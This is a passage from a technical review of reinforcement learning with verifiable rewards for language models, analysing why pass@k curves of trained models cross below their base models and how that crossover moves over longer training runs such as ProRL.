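A reward for correct answers would then raise the log-odds of success on both problems equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Yang's exact formula for sharpening combined with a reward includes a term for this effect. The success rate p alone doesn't determine the outcome, which also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

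This spread lowers pass@k at large k even when it leaves the average success rate unchanged. For example, if two problems each have a success rate of 1%, and training raises one to 2% and lowers the other to 0, average pass@1 stays at 1% but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly attributes crossovers to a polarisation in which the model becomes nearly certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others.

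Ignoring the spread in final success rates among equally hard problems also distorts the estimated slope. When Yang allowed for this spread, the average slopes were 0.96 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0.84 for ProRL-1.5B, and the typical hard problem improved. Single-curve fits gave slopes of 1.24 and 1.81 because a few failed problems bent the curve downward, which would suggest that training makes hard problems worse in general. The single curve also predicted ProRL's crossover at k = 11, but the observed crossover was at k = 25.

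To check how much of the crossover the spread accounts for, Yang then replaced the different outcomes at each base success rate in the fitted model with their average. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51. The table above is therefore a good guide to which movements are possible, but not to how real models produce them.

### Locked problems

A problem is locked if the base model solves it at least once in n samples but the RL-trained model never solves it in n samples. With 128 samples per model, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems out of 1,060 (3.1%). The share was lower for two 7-billion-parameter models without a supported crossover, at 1.3% for AceReason-Nemotron-7B and 2.1% for Skywork-OR1-7B.

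Removing the locked problems from the benchmark eliminated both crossovers. At k = 128, DeepScaleR then led its base model by 1.2 points and ProRL by 1.1. This is partly true by construction, because the locked problems are the only ones that count against the trained model when k equals the number of samples. Yang's more informative control removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The crossovers remained, at k = 18 and k = 17, so general difficulty doesn't account for the loss.

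Some problems are probably locked only by chance. If RL leaves a model's success rate on a problem unchanged at 1 in 128, the model has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, 59% were locked for DeepScaleR and 44% for ProRL, so chance could account for many of these. To see which problems stay locked, Yang sampled 4,352 answers to each of the 22 problems that were locked for ProRL in the evaluation with a 16k-token limit. ProRL never solved 13 of them, so its success rate on those is either zero or very low.

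On locked problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong result. The most common wrong result made up 51% to 58% of the answers in the evaluations with a 32k limit and 88% in ProRL's evaluation at 16k, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that were not locked. In about half the cases, the repeated result was also the base model's most common mistake, as the sharpening example would predict. The failures don't come from the token limit or the answer checker, since more than 99% of the answers to locked problems finished normally with a readable final result, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed.

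Yang's own GRPO runs show the same narrowing across a whole benchmark. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final results per problem, and the GRPO models gave 4.0 to 4.4. The share of answers that reached the most common result rose from 51% to 83–85%.

Yang also tested whether ProRL could solve nine problems it persistently failed when given the opening of a correct solution written by the base model. With openings of 128 tokens or fewer, none of the continuations succeeded. The success rate was 0.7% with 512 tokens, 2.3% with 2,048 and 17.2% with 4,096. Going wrong in the first few sentences therefore can't fully explain the failures.

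One of the solutions Yang examined shows how a late failure can happen. The correct result was 179/250, but the trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In the examined solution, the model identified the overlap between two regions, which the correct calculation has to include, but then dropped it and returned to the simpler calculation. Nine problems and a few examined solutions are too few to show how common this is, but they are consistent with the large share of repeated results.

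### Movement as a balance of two counts

Locked problems also give a simple way to describe movement. If an evaluator draws n answers from each model for each of m problems, then

D(n) = (newly solved − locked) / m,

where a newly solved problem is one that the trained model solves at least once and the base model never does. All other problems cancel out. DeepScaleR's loss of 2.0 points at k = 128 corresponds to 12 newly solved problems and 33 locked ones, since (12 − 33)/1,060 is about −0.020.

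At the crossover, the numbers of newly solved and locked problems are equal on average. Suppose an early checkpoint crosses its base model at k = 32 on a benchmark of 1,000 problems, with 20 newly solved and 20 locked when each model gets 32 attempts. If a later checkpoint has 30 newly solved and 25 locked, it leads by 0.5 percentage points at k = 32, and the crossover moves to a larger k. If it has 22 newly solved and 30 locked, it trails by 0.8 percentage points, and the crossover moves to a smaller k. Longer training can therefore lock more problems and still move the crossover to a larger k, as long as the number of newly solved problems increases by more.

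Both counts depend on how many answers the evaluator draws, and a newly solved problem may be one that the base model needs more attempts to solve. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found such cases with a text-to-image model. With 128 attempts per prompt, only the RL-trained model succeeded on 20 prompts, and only the base model succeeded on 3. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeded on half of those 20.

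If some problems are locked permanently, the crossover can be very sensitive to their number. The trained model's failure rate cannot fall below the share of locked problems, while the base model's failure rate keeps falling as k grows. In Yang's model, the base model's failure rate on a benchmark with many hard problems is proportional to k^(−a) at large k. Suppose a = 0.5 and the base model still fails on 10% of problems at k = 100. Its failure rate then falls to 6% at about k = 280 and to 3% at about k = 1,100. Doubling the locked share from 3% to 6% would therefore reduce the k at which the crossover occurs by a factor of about four, if the trained model had solved every other problem by then.

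### Rare correct answers that training never samples

Training may lose rarely solved problems because it seldom samples a correct answer to them. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1−p)^G. At a success rate of 0.2%, 98.4% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so produce no reward. If training visits that problem ten times and its success rate doesn't change, there is an 85% chance that no correct answer ever appears. Yet the base model has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

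*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes crossovers to rare correct answers that are missing from the groups of answers sampled in training. A group without a correct answer provides no signal, so the damage comes from updates on other problems, which make the model's output less varied. If these updates make a correct answer even rarer before a group contains it, training may never reinforce it.

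In Zhou's simplified model, problems with a base success rate above a threshold end at 100% and those below it end at 0%. A higher threshold would leave more problems at 0% and move the crossover inward. Yang's data rule out a single response curve like this one, in which equally hard problems always end at the same success rate. But the underlying mechanism may still be right, because whether a rare correct answer appears early or late is partly luck, so two equally hard training problems could end at very different success rates. Yang accepts missed successes as a natural source of the spread.

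Zhou's measurements only weakly support the explanation. In a study of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 problems that the base model rarely solved but could usually recover with many samples. However, the paper's appendix lists an overall average of 201 lost problems, which is less than the average for that one group. Without an explanation for the difference, the counts are hard to rely on.

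GRPO also partly compensates for rarity by giving correct answers a larger advantage when they are rare. When one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer when four are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 problems with independent success rates and found that GRPO raised the success rates of the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, stalled on them. The share of groups without a signal closely followed the formula p^G + (1−p)^G, which also counts groups where every answer is correct.

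If missed groups were the main cause, larger groups should move the crossover to a higher k. Yang's runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers crossed their base model at k = 214, 178 and 234, which shows no clear trend. This is a weak test because the intervals around the three crossovers overlap widely and the larger groups still miss often. For a problem with a 1% success rate, the chance that a group contains no correct answer falls only from 96% with four answers to 85% with sixteen.

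Another difficulty is that the locked problems come from evaluations rather than training. Yang removed DeepScaleR's training problems from the set of 1,060, so DeepScaleR never sampled answers to any of the remaining problems during training. Missed successes in training can affect its performance on them only through what it learns from similar problems.

### Strategies shared between problems

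*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* models that indirect effect by treating a language model as choosing from a set of solution strategies, each of which works on only some problems. Training increases the weight of strategies with high average success rates. Because the weights must add up to 1, the other strategies lose weight, and problems that only they can solve become harder.

An invented example illustrates the effect on the crossover. Strategy A succeeds in 50% of attempts on 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. Strategy B solves only the remaining 10% of problems, and succeeds on them in 10% of attempts. The base model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. The table applies the paper's update rule, which multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(tf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and t is the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

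| Training t | Weight of B | Pass@1 | Success rate on B's problems | k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 36.2% | 2.0% | |
| 1 | 13.9% | 38.9% | 1.4% | 9 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 43.8% | 0.27% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 44.9% | 0.03% | 8 |

The crossover moves inward only slightly between t = 1 and t = 10, from k* = 9 to k* = 8, while the success rate on B's problems falls by a factor of more than 40. Performance on hard problems can therefore drop sharply while the crossover barely moves.

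The paper's results also link larger pass@1 gains to earlier crossovers. The paper considers the policy with the highest pass@1 among those that keep every problem's success rate above a chosen fraction of its base rate. Lowering that fraction raises pass@1 and moves the crossover to smaller k. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, pass@1 cannot improve while every problem stays at or above its base success rate.

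In the paper's theory, whether a crossover occurs depends on which strategies solve the hardest problems. If only strategies with below-average success can solve them, a crossover always occurs. If a strong strategy also works on them, there may be no crossover, even though performance on some other problem gets worse. The paper confirms both cases in simulations but trains no language model. Nobody can directly observe a language model's strategies or their weights, so it is hard to tell which case applies to a real training run. The paper also links larger gains to earlier crossovers, but it does so by comparing the best available policies, which a real run need not pass through.

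### Why longer training might reverse the direction

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, predict that the crossover can change direction during a run. They analyse a single token choice without a KL penalty. The expected update to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so training hardly affects a rare token at first, even if it is the best choice.

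In the first stage, training mostly shifts probability from bad tokens to good ones that the model already uses often. The best token remains rare or becomes rarer, and the set of problems the model can solve may shrink. In the second stage, the common good token is close to its maximum probability and gains little more. When the model samples the best token, that token receives a positive advantage and starts to take probability from the common one. This suggests that the crossover moves inward first and then outward.

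The second stage needs a difference in reward between the two tokens. If both always led to a correct answer, every group would contain only correct answers and every advantage would be zero. The argument therefore fits a step in a longer solution better than a final answer. For example, a common method might lead to a correct result in 70% of attempts and a rare one in 95%, so switching to the rare method would raise the average reward.

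It also requires the model to sample the rare token sometimes. ProRL produced no correct answer in 4,352 attempts on each of 13 locked problems, which suggests a success rate below about 0.07% on each. If training included such a problem, a group of 16 answers would contain a correct one at most about 1% of the time. Longer training on that problem would provide almost no signal, so any recovery would have to come mainly from updates on other problems.

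## Checkpoints measured along a single training run

In theory, the crossover k* could move either way as training continues, so the direction has to be measured. The most direct method is to compare several checkpoints from one run with the base model, so that only the amount of training differs. In most published sweeps of this kind, pass@k at large k falls as training continues, but in two it rises for at least part of the run.

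### A run of 450 steps

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a purely pretrained model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested on another 821 from the same set and on MATH500. Each training step sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems. The table gives pass@k in per cent at four points in the run.

| Steps | Training problems, k = 1 | k = 256 | Omni-MATH test, k = 1 | k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | k = 256 |
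|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On MATH500 at k = 256, the trained model leads the base by 1.0 points at step 150, then trails it by 0.2 at step 300 and by 0.8 at step 450. If the curves cross only once, the crossover moved from above k = 256 to below it between steps 150 and 300.

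However, these differences amount to very few problems. With 256 answers per problem, the step-150 model solved five more of the 500 problems than the base model, the step-300 model one fewer and the step-450 model four fewer. Even if those four were the only problems whose status changed, a split of four to none would occur one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely.

Other runs give some support to the early lead on MATH500. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with five other algorithms, apparently also for 150 steps, since the GRPO row in that comparison matches the step-150 row here. All six models beat the base at k = 256 on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. But all six comparisons use the same measurement of the base model, so if that score was low by chance, all six leads are overstated.

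The decline on the Omni-MATH test problems is much clearer. The deficit at k = 256 grows from 0.8 points to 2.5 and then to 5.2, or from about 6 problems to 20 and then 42. Chance could easily explain a deficit of 6 problems, but it could explain one of 42 only if more than 450 of the 821 problems had changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse.

A growing deficit at k = 256 doesn't show which way the crossover moved. The direction depends on whether the pivot, the k at which the curves of successive checkpoints cross, lies below the old k*. The pivot can't be located from the table because it has no values between k = 1 and k = 256.

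A rough estimate is possible if D(k) is assumed to fall by the same amount with every doubling of k:

| Steps | D(1), test problems | D(256), test problems | Straight-line k*, test problems | Straight-line k*, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +14.9 | −0.8 | about 190 | about 190 |
| 300 | +16.9 | −2.5 | about 125 | about 170 |
| 450 | +18.1 | −5.2 | about 75 | about 165 |

Under this assumption, the crossover k falls by a factor of about 2.5 on the test problems and hardly changes on the training problems. The assumption is crude, because it gives crossovers of about 47 and 60 for DeepScaleR and ProRL in Yang's data, where the full curves cross at 22 and 25.

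The estimate for step 150 is particularly weak because the curves could have crossed well before k = 256 and still show only a small deficit there. The gap can stay tiny over a wide range of k, as in one of Yang's GRPO runs. If the step-150 model had crossed at k = 60 and then stayed just below the base curve, the crossover could have moved outward by step 450 despite the larger deficit. The test results make inward movement more likely, but the table doesn't prove it.

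### Longer training or repeated problems

The run also confounds training length with repetition. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps are almost 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems. In the last 150 steps, pass@1 rises by 8.9 points on the training problems and by 1.2 points on the test problems. The gap between the two sets grows from 1 point at step 150 to 14 at step 450. The model is therefore learning particular problems, and the loss at large k might come from this overfitting rather than from the number of updates.

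Overfitting would also fit the pattern at k = 256, where pass@k falls by 2.9 points on the training problems and 5.2 points on the test problems by step 450. Training can preserve rare correct answers to the training problems by rewarding them when it revisits those problems, but it never rewards answers to the test problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, report an even clearer case of late training bringing little benefit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (full passes), with eight answers per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed around 72%. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

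These figures indicate the direction of the crossover's movement more clearly than those of Yue and colleagues, because the gain at k = 1 is so small. On the same straight-line assumption, the pivot between epochs 5 and 20 is below k = 2. The epoch-20 model is then worse at almost every k, so any crossover above k = 2 at epoch 5 must have moved to a smaller k. Even if the pivot were somewhat above 2, a crossover in the tens or hundreds would still have moved in that direction. But this run, too, repeated its training problems many times.

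A third run avoids that problem. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, again without a KL penalty. Their runs used 64 problems per step for 500 steps, a total of 32,000, so they made less than one full pass through the data. Pass@1, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Math500 and Minerva, rose steadily. Average pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling until the end.

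In the averaged curves, the crossover therefore moved from above k = 256 to below it, and repeated training on the same problems can't be the reason. Overfitting may have worsened the decline in the other two runs, but pass@k at large k can fall without overfitting.

In the final scores for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gap between GRPO and the base model varied by benchmark. At k = 256, GRPO trailed the base by 5.6 points on Minerva and 0.6 on Math500. At k = 1,024, it trailed by 8.1 points on AIME 2024, or between two and three problems out of 30. The evaluation limited the Qwen models to 3,072 tokens per answer because of their short context window, so a change in answer length during training could account for part of the trend.

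An earlier study also reported such a decline in a much smaller model. According to Yue and colleagues, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k fell quickly and did not recover when they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. That experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, and it didn't examine how the trained model related to its base.

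### Runs in which pass@k rises

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a decline followed by a partial recovery. They trained GURU-7B from the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and tables. They used GRPO without a KL penalty for three epochs, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem.

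Cheng and colleagues compared pass@k at different training steps on three benchmarks: AIME24, ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, and Code I/O, where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs. Until about step 160, which they give as the end of the first epoch, pass@1 rose and pass@k at the largest measured k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. They describe the later change as a horizontal shift of the whole curve, meaning the model needed fewer attempts to reach the same score.

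In the first phase, the pass@k curve rotates, so the direction in which the crossover moves again depends on the pivot. In the second phase, the later curve is higher at every k, so any crossover with the base model must move to a larger k. The finished GURU-7B crosses its base at k = 64 on AIME24. If AIME24 followed the described pattern throughout, the crossover at step 160 was at a k below 64. These positions are imprecise because AIME24 has only 30 problems.

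*Ring-Zero* (2026), by contrast, applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters and found that pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as an early phase in which training unlocks abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and a later phase in which the model learns to use them more reliably.

If the trained model was above its base at k = 1,024 from early on and never fell back, any crossover stayed beyond 1,024, so we can't tell which way it moved. The early rise could also simply come from learning the required answer format, which models without instruction tuning often fail to follow. Learning it would raise pass@k at every k. The small gain on MATH500 in the first 150 steps of Yue and colleagues' run could have the same cause.

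The amount of training differs greatly between these runs, and a step is not a common unit:

| Run | Base model | Problems × answers per step | Passes over the training problems | Pass@k at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and others | 64 × 8 | 0.8 | Falls, below the base after about 300 of 500 steps |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 512 × 16 | 3 | Falls until about step 160, then rises slowly |
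| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 answers per problem | 20 | Falls between epochs 5 and 20 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 128 × 8 | 29 | Falls through step 450 on Omni-MATH |

GURU-7B had sampled about 1.3 million answers when its curve began to recover. Yue and colleagues' entire run sampled about 460,000, and Nguyen and colleagues' sampled 256,000, so both may have ended before a similar recovery could begin. GURU's broader training data may also explain the difference, since it includes tasks like ARC-AGI and Code I/O that are probably rare in pretraining. No published run varies training length and data breadth separately.

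### Does the recovery fit the two-stage theory?

GURU's pattern resembles the one Yao and colleagues predict, in which training first narrows what the model can solve and later widens it. They demonstrate the two stages in a toy setting with a handful of possible actions, so GURU is a more realistic test of the prediction, although it wasn't designed as one.

Their formula for the expected update also suggests why a recovery would be slow. Suppose a model chooses a good token 90% of the time, a bad one 9% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, and these lead to a correct answer 70%, 10% and 95% of the time. The expected update lowers the log-probability of the best token by about 0.034 times the learning rate, because the good token is still gaining probability from the bad one and this gain also takes probability from the best one.

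Once the bad token is down to 0.1% and the common one is at 98.9%, the best token begins to gain, but only by about 0.004 times the learning rate. The recovery in this example is eight times slower than the loss. (The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is nearly the same in both cases.)

The other runs give the theory less support. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report a lower pass@256 after 20 epochs than after 5, although pass@1 had long since levelled off, which is when the second stage should begin. In *Ring-Zero*, expansion came first, the reverse of the predicted order. The theory also doesn't specify when the change should happen in a real run, so if pass@k doesn't recover, the explanation can always be that training was too short.

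### Entropy during training

Cheng and colleagues noticed that the turn in GURU's pass@k coincided with a change in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy fell rapidly until step 160 and then levelled off. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes the same two stages in RLVR more generally, with rapid gains while entropy falls, followed by small gains while entropy changes little.

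Low entropy reduces pass@k at large k because repeated attempts resemble each other, but it does not explain the whole loss. Yue and colleagues tested this on public RLVR models from the SimpleRL-Zoo family by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. On AMC23, for example, going from 0.6 to 0.9 raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, the base model's level. Pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the trained model still fell behind the base.

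Cheng and colleagues also found that a higher temperature or a looser cut-off on unlikely tokens raised GURU's pass@k at large k. Both results suggest that sampling settings can move a measured crossover to a larger k without changing the model. They also suggest that entropy accounts for only part of the loss. A higher temperature makes all of the model's output more random, but it doesn't specifically restore the correct solutions that training made rare.

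Entropy is an unreliable guide to the crossover because two checkpoints with equal entropy can give different probabilities to a rare correct solution. GURU's pass@k rose after its entropy had levelled off.

### Problems gained and lost along the way

A change in pass@256 is the net effect of the model becoming able to solve some problems and losing the ability to solve others. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured the losses directly by following benchmark questions across the checkpoints of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning runs. The models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end, even though overall performance improved.

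Much of this could be random variation between attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a question throughout training and gets one attempt at each of eight checkpoints. There is about a 50% chance that it succeeds at least once before the last checkpoint and fails at the last, in which case the question would count as forgotten even though the model's ability to solve it had not changed. The final model might also solve a question it got wrong once if it had more attempts.

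To improve results, the paper uses temporal sampling, which divides the k attempts among the most recent checkpoints instead of drawing them all from the last one. This can help when different checkpoints fail on different questions, because slightly earlier checkpoints can still produce some solutions that the final model misses.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues use a stricter criterion: whether a checkpoint solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Some problems that the base model never solved became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved, so the total fell despite the gains.

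They attribute the losses to what they call overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Such updates became more common during the run, as the share of training weight on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

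The argument is too strong for hard problems, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Reinforcing that lucky answer can still raise pass@256 considerably.

An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues still supports the main claim. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts. It fell when they trained on problems with higher success rates, and fell further as the success rate increased. GRPO couldn't learn from problems with no successes, because all its advantages there are zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1, so their training can still make those answers less likely when no correct one appears.

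### Interference between problems

Overtraining doesn't explain why an update on one problem damages another. Nguyen and colleagues describe the mechanism as interference. Suppose training updates the model on answer y to problem x, with advantage A and learning rate η. For a small η, the log-probability of another answer, y′ to problem x′, changes by approximately

η × A × K,

where K is the dot product of two gradients, those of the log-probabilities of y and y′. K is positive if the changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely, and negative if they make it less likely. Rewarding a correct answer therefore harms a correct answer elsewhere when K is negative. Penalising a wrong answer does so when K is positive, for example because a failed solution uses a method that works on another problem.

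Computing K directly takes too much compute for a large model, so Nguyen and colleagues measured its effects. They sampled four base-model answers to each training problem and tracked the probabilities of those answers during the run. The average probability of the correct answers fell, and each update had a stronger effect on answers outside its batch. The model was becoming less able to change its behaviour on one problem without changing it on others.

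Training can make the base model's own solutions less likely without reducing pass@k, because the trained model may solve the same problems in another way. To test whether the two are linked, Nguyen and colleagues picked pairs of checkpoints from the run. For each pair, they compared the change in the probability of correct solutions to the test problems with the change in pass@128. They report a strong correlation on all four benchmarks.

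The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. Both quantities drift in one direction during training, so two checkpoints that are further apart will usually differ more in both. Many pairs also share a checkpoint or cover overlapping parts of the run, so they aren't independent tests. Anything else that changed steadily with training, such as entropy, might correlate similarly with pass@128.

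A change in how the model solved Minerva problems illustrates this account. Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in ordinary language or by writing code. At the start of training, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the share of solutions using code fell steadily, and pass@k on Minerva also fell. This closely resembles the shared-strategies model in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*.

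### Larger groups and rewards for pass@k

If training loses rare solutions because it seldom samples them, sampling more answers per problem should help. Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 and found a higher pass@128, although the base model still overtook the trained one. But they stopped this run at 220 steps because of its cost, before pass@1 had converged. In their main run, pass@k at large k falls with training, so a less fully trained model should score higher at k = 128 anyway. The higher pass@128 could therefore come from the extra answers, the shorter training or both.

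Another possibility is to reward pass@k instead of single attempts. If p is the success rate on a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and 0.06 at 50%. A pass@8 objective would therefore give about 120 times as much weight to the problem with the 1% success rate, and would almost stop training on problems the model had learned to solve reliably. In principle, this should slow the late decline at large k.

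The checkpoint evidence for this is indirect because it comes from methods that select or reweight problems rather than reward pass@k itself. Nguyen and colleagues' method, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adds a different type of KL penalty. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k at large k rose throughout training under SELF but fell under GRPO. On AIME 2024, the final pass@1024 was 80.9% for SELF, 67.8% for GRPO and 75.9% for the base model. On Minerva, SELF's pass@256 of 68.8% was higher than GRPO's 65.1% but lower than the base model's 70.7%.

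Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose a similar method that estimates how much each problem can still contribute to pass@k and directs updates accordingly. On two difficult benchmarks, it stayed ahead of the base model on average across the measured range of k, while standard methods fell behind at large k. Choosing which problems the updates come from can therefore reverse the decline seen with more training, though SELF also adds a penalty, so it is hard to say how much of its result comes from problem selection.

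### Is the crossover nearly fixed?

A simpler hypothesis is that the crossover hardly moves. Each combination of base model and benchmark would have its own k*, which stays about the same regardless of the RL algorithm or the length of training. More training would then raise the trained model's pass@k below k* and lower it above k*.

Pass@k never falls as k grows, so a trained model's pass@1 can't exceed its pass@k at the crossover, where it and the base model score the same. If the crossover stayed at the same k throughout training, the base model's score there would be an upper limit on pass@1 however long training continued. A researcher could then find that limit with a short training run.

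Some of the evidence is compatible with a nearly fixed crossover. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with three trained models slightly ahead of the base model's 69.1% and three behind. The straight-line estimates for their GRPO run barely change on the training problems. Yang's estimates for DeepScaleR and ProRL, which share a base model but had very different amounts of training, are also close to each other.

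However, this kind of agreement is easy to get because the curves are nearly parallel around the crossing. The same straight-line method puts the crossover at about k = 140 for two of the six algorithms, while three others are still ahead of the base model at k = 256. These scores are all within three points of each other, but the crossovers can differ by a factor of two or more.

Three of the training runs contradict a strictly fixed crossover:

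- In Nguyen and colleagues' run, the average pass@256 started at or above the base model's and fell below it after about 300 steps, so the crossover passed k = 256 on the way in.
- In GURU's second phase, the whole curve rose. A curve that is higher at every k can't meet the base model at the same point as before.
- In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, a fixed crossover would have to coincide with the pivot, which the straight-line estimate puts below k = 2. A crossover that early is implausible, since GRPO raised the same base model's pass@1 on Minerva from 11.6% to 29.4% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

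The proposed ceiling is also too high to test with these runs. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model's score at any of the estimated crossovers would be above 50%, while the trained model's pass@1 reached only 28.3% after 450 steps. A run would have to bring pass@1 much closer to the base model's crossover score before the ceiling could have a visible effect.

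## Training runs of thousands of steps

Most of the runs in the previous section stopped after a few hundred steps. Supporters of longer training argue that such runs end before a model has time to find new solutions. If they are right, the crossover should move to a higher k*, or disappear, in runs of thousands of steps. The best-known example of such a run is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which NVIDIA presented in May 2025 as evidence that long training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

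In later evaluations, ProRL's model stays ahead of its base model for thousands of attempts on some puzzles but falls behind after about 25 attempts on competition mathematics. Another model trained from the same base falls behind only slightly earlier on competition mathematics, although it had improved less over the base.

### How ProRL keeps a long run going

ProRL's base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The RLVR run covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers.

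*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes to GRPO that keep ProRL's answers varied over a long run. GRPO normally limits how far one update can change a token's probability. ProRL allows larger increases than decreases, so a rare token that led to a correct answer can gain more probability from each update. It also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since they provide no training signal. It uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent one.

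These resets let the model move further from the base model. If the base model stays the reference throughout training, the log-odds of success on every problem are 1/λ higher at the exact optimum than in the base model. After a reset, the penalty is measured from the new reference, so in the ideal case the next stretch of training can add another 1/λ. With repeated resets, the penalty limits how fast the model moves away from the base model, but not the total distance.

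ProRL also trains on far more answers than the shorter runs. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL v2, a later version that had completed 3,000 steps. With 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, that is about 25 million answers, if the batch size stayed the same throughout. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000, less than 2% as many.

### Objections to ProRL's own comparison

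The ProRL paper plots pass@k for the base model, an intermediate checkpoint and the final checkpoint. Critics object that the intermediate checkpoint is already far from the base model, so it can't show where the crossover was early in training. Without that starting point, readers can't tell whether later training moved the crossover to a larger k. The final checkpoint also appears to score lower than the intermediate one at the largest k on most of the plots, which fits the pattern Yue and colleagues described.

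The paper also uses pass@16 to illustrate its main claim, but a rise in pass@16 is weak evidence of how the crossover moves. If the crossover falls from k = 40 to k = 30, pass@16 can still rise throughout training because 16 is below both values.

The base model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures only what RLVR adds after distillation. Comparing the RL-trained model with the original pretrained Qwen model instead might move the crossover to a much larger k, but part of that shift would come from distillation.

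### Crossovers on puzzle tasks

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its first version with many more attempts. On 15 Reasoning Gym tasks, they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question. The table shows pass@k in per cent for eight of these tasks.

| Task | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k | Base model overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
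| Computing powers | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 | between k = 8 and 16 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 | between k = 64 and 128 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 | between k = 128 and 256 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 | never, both reach 100% |
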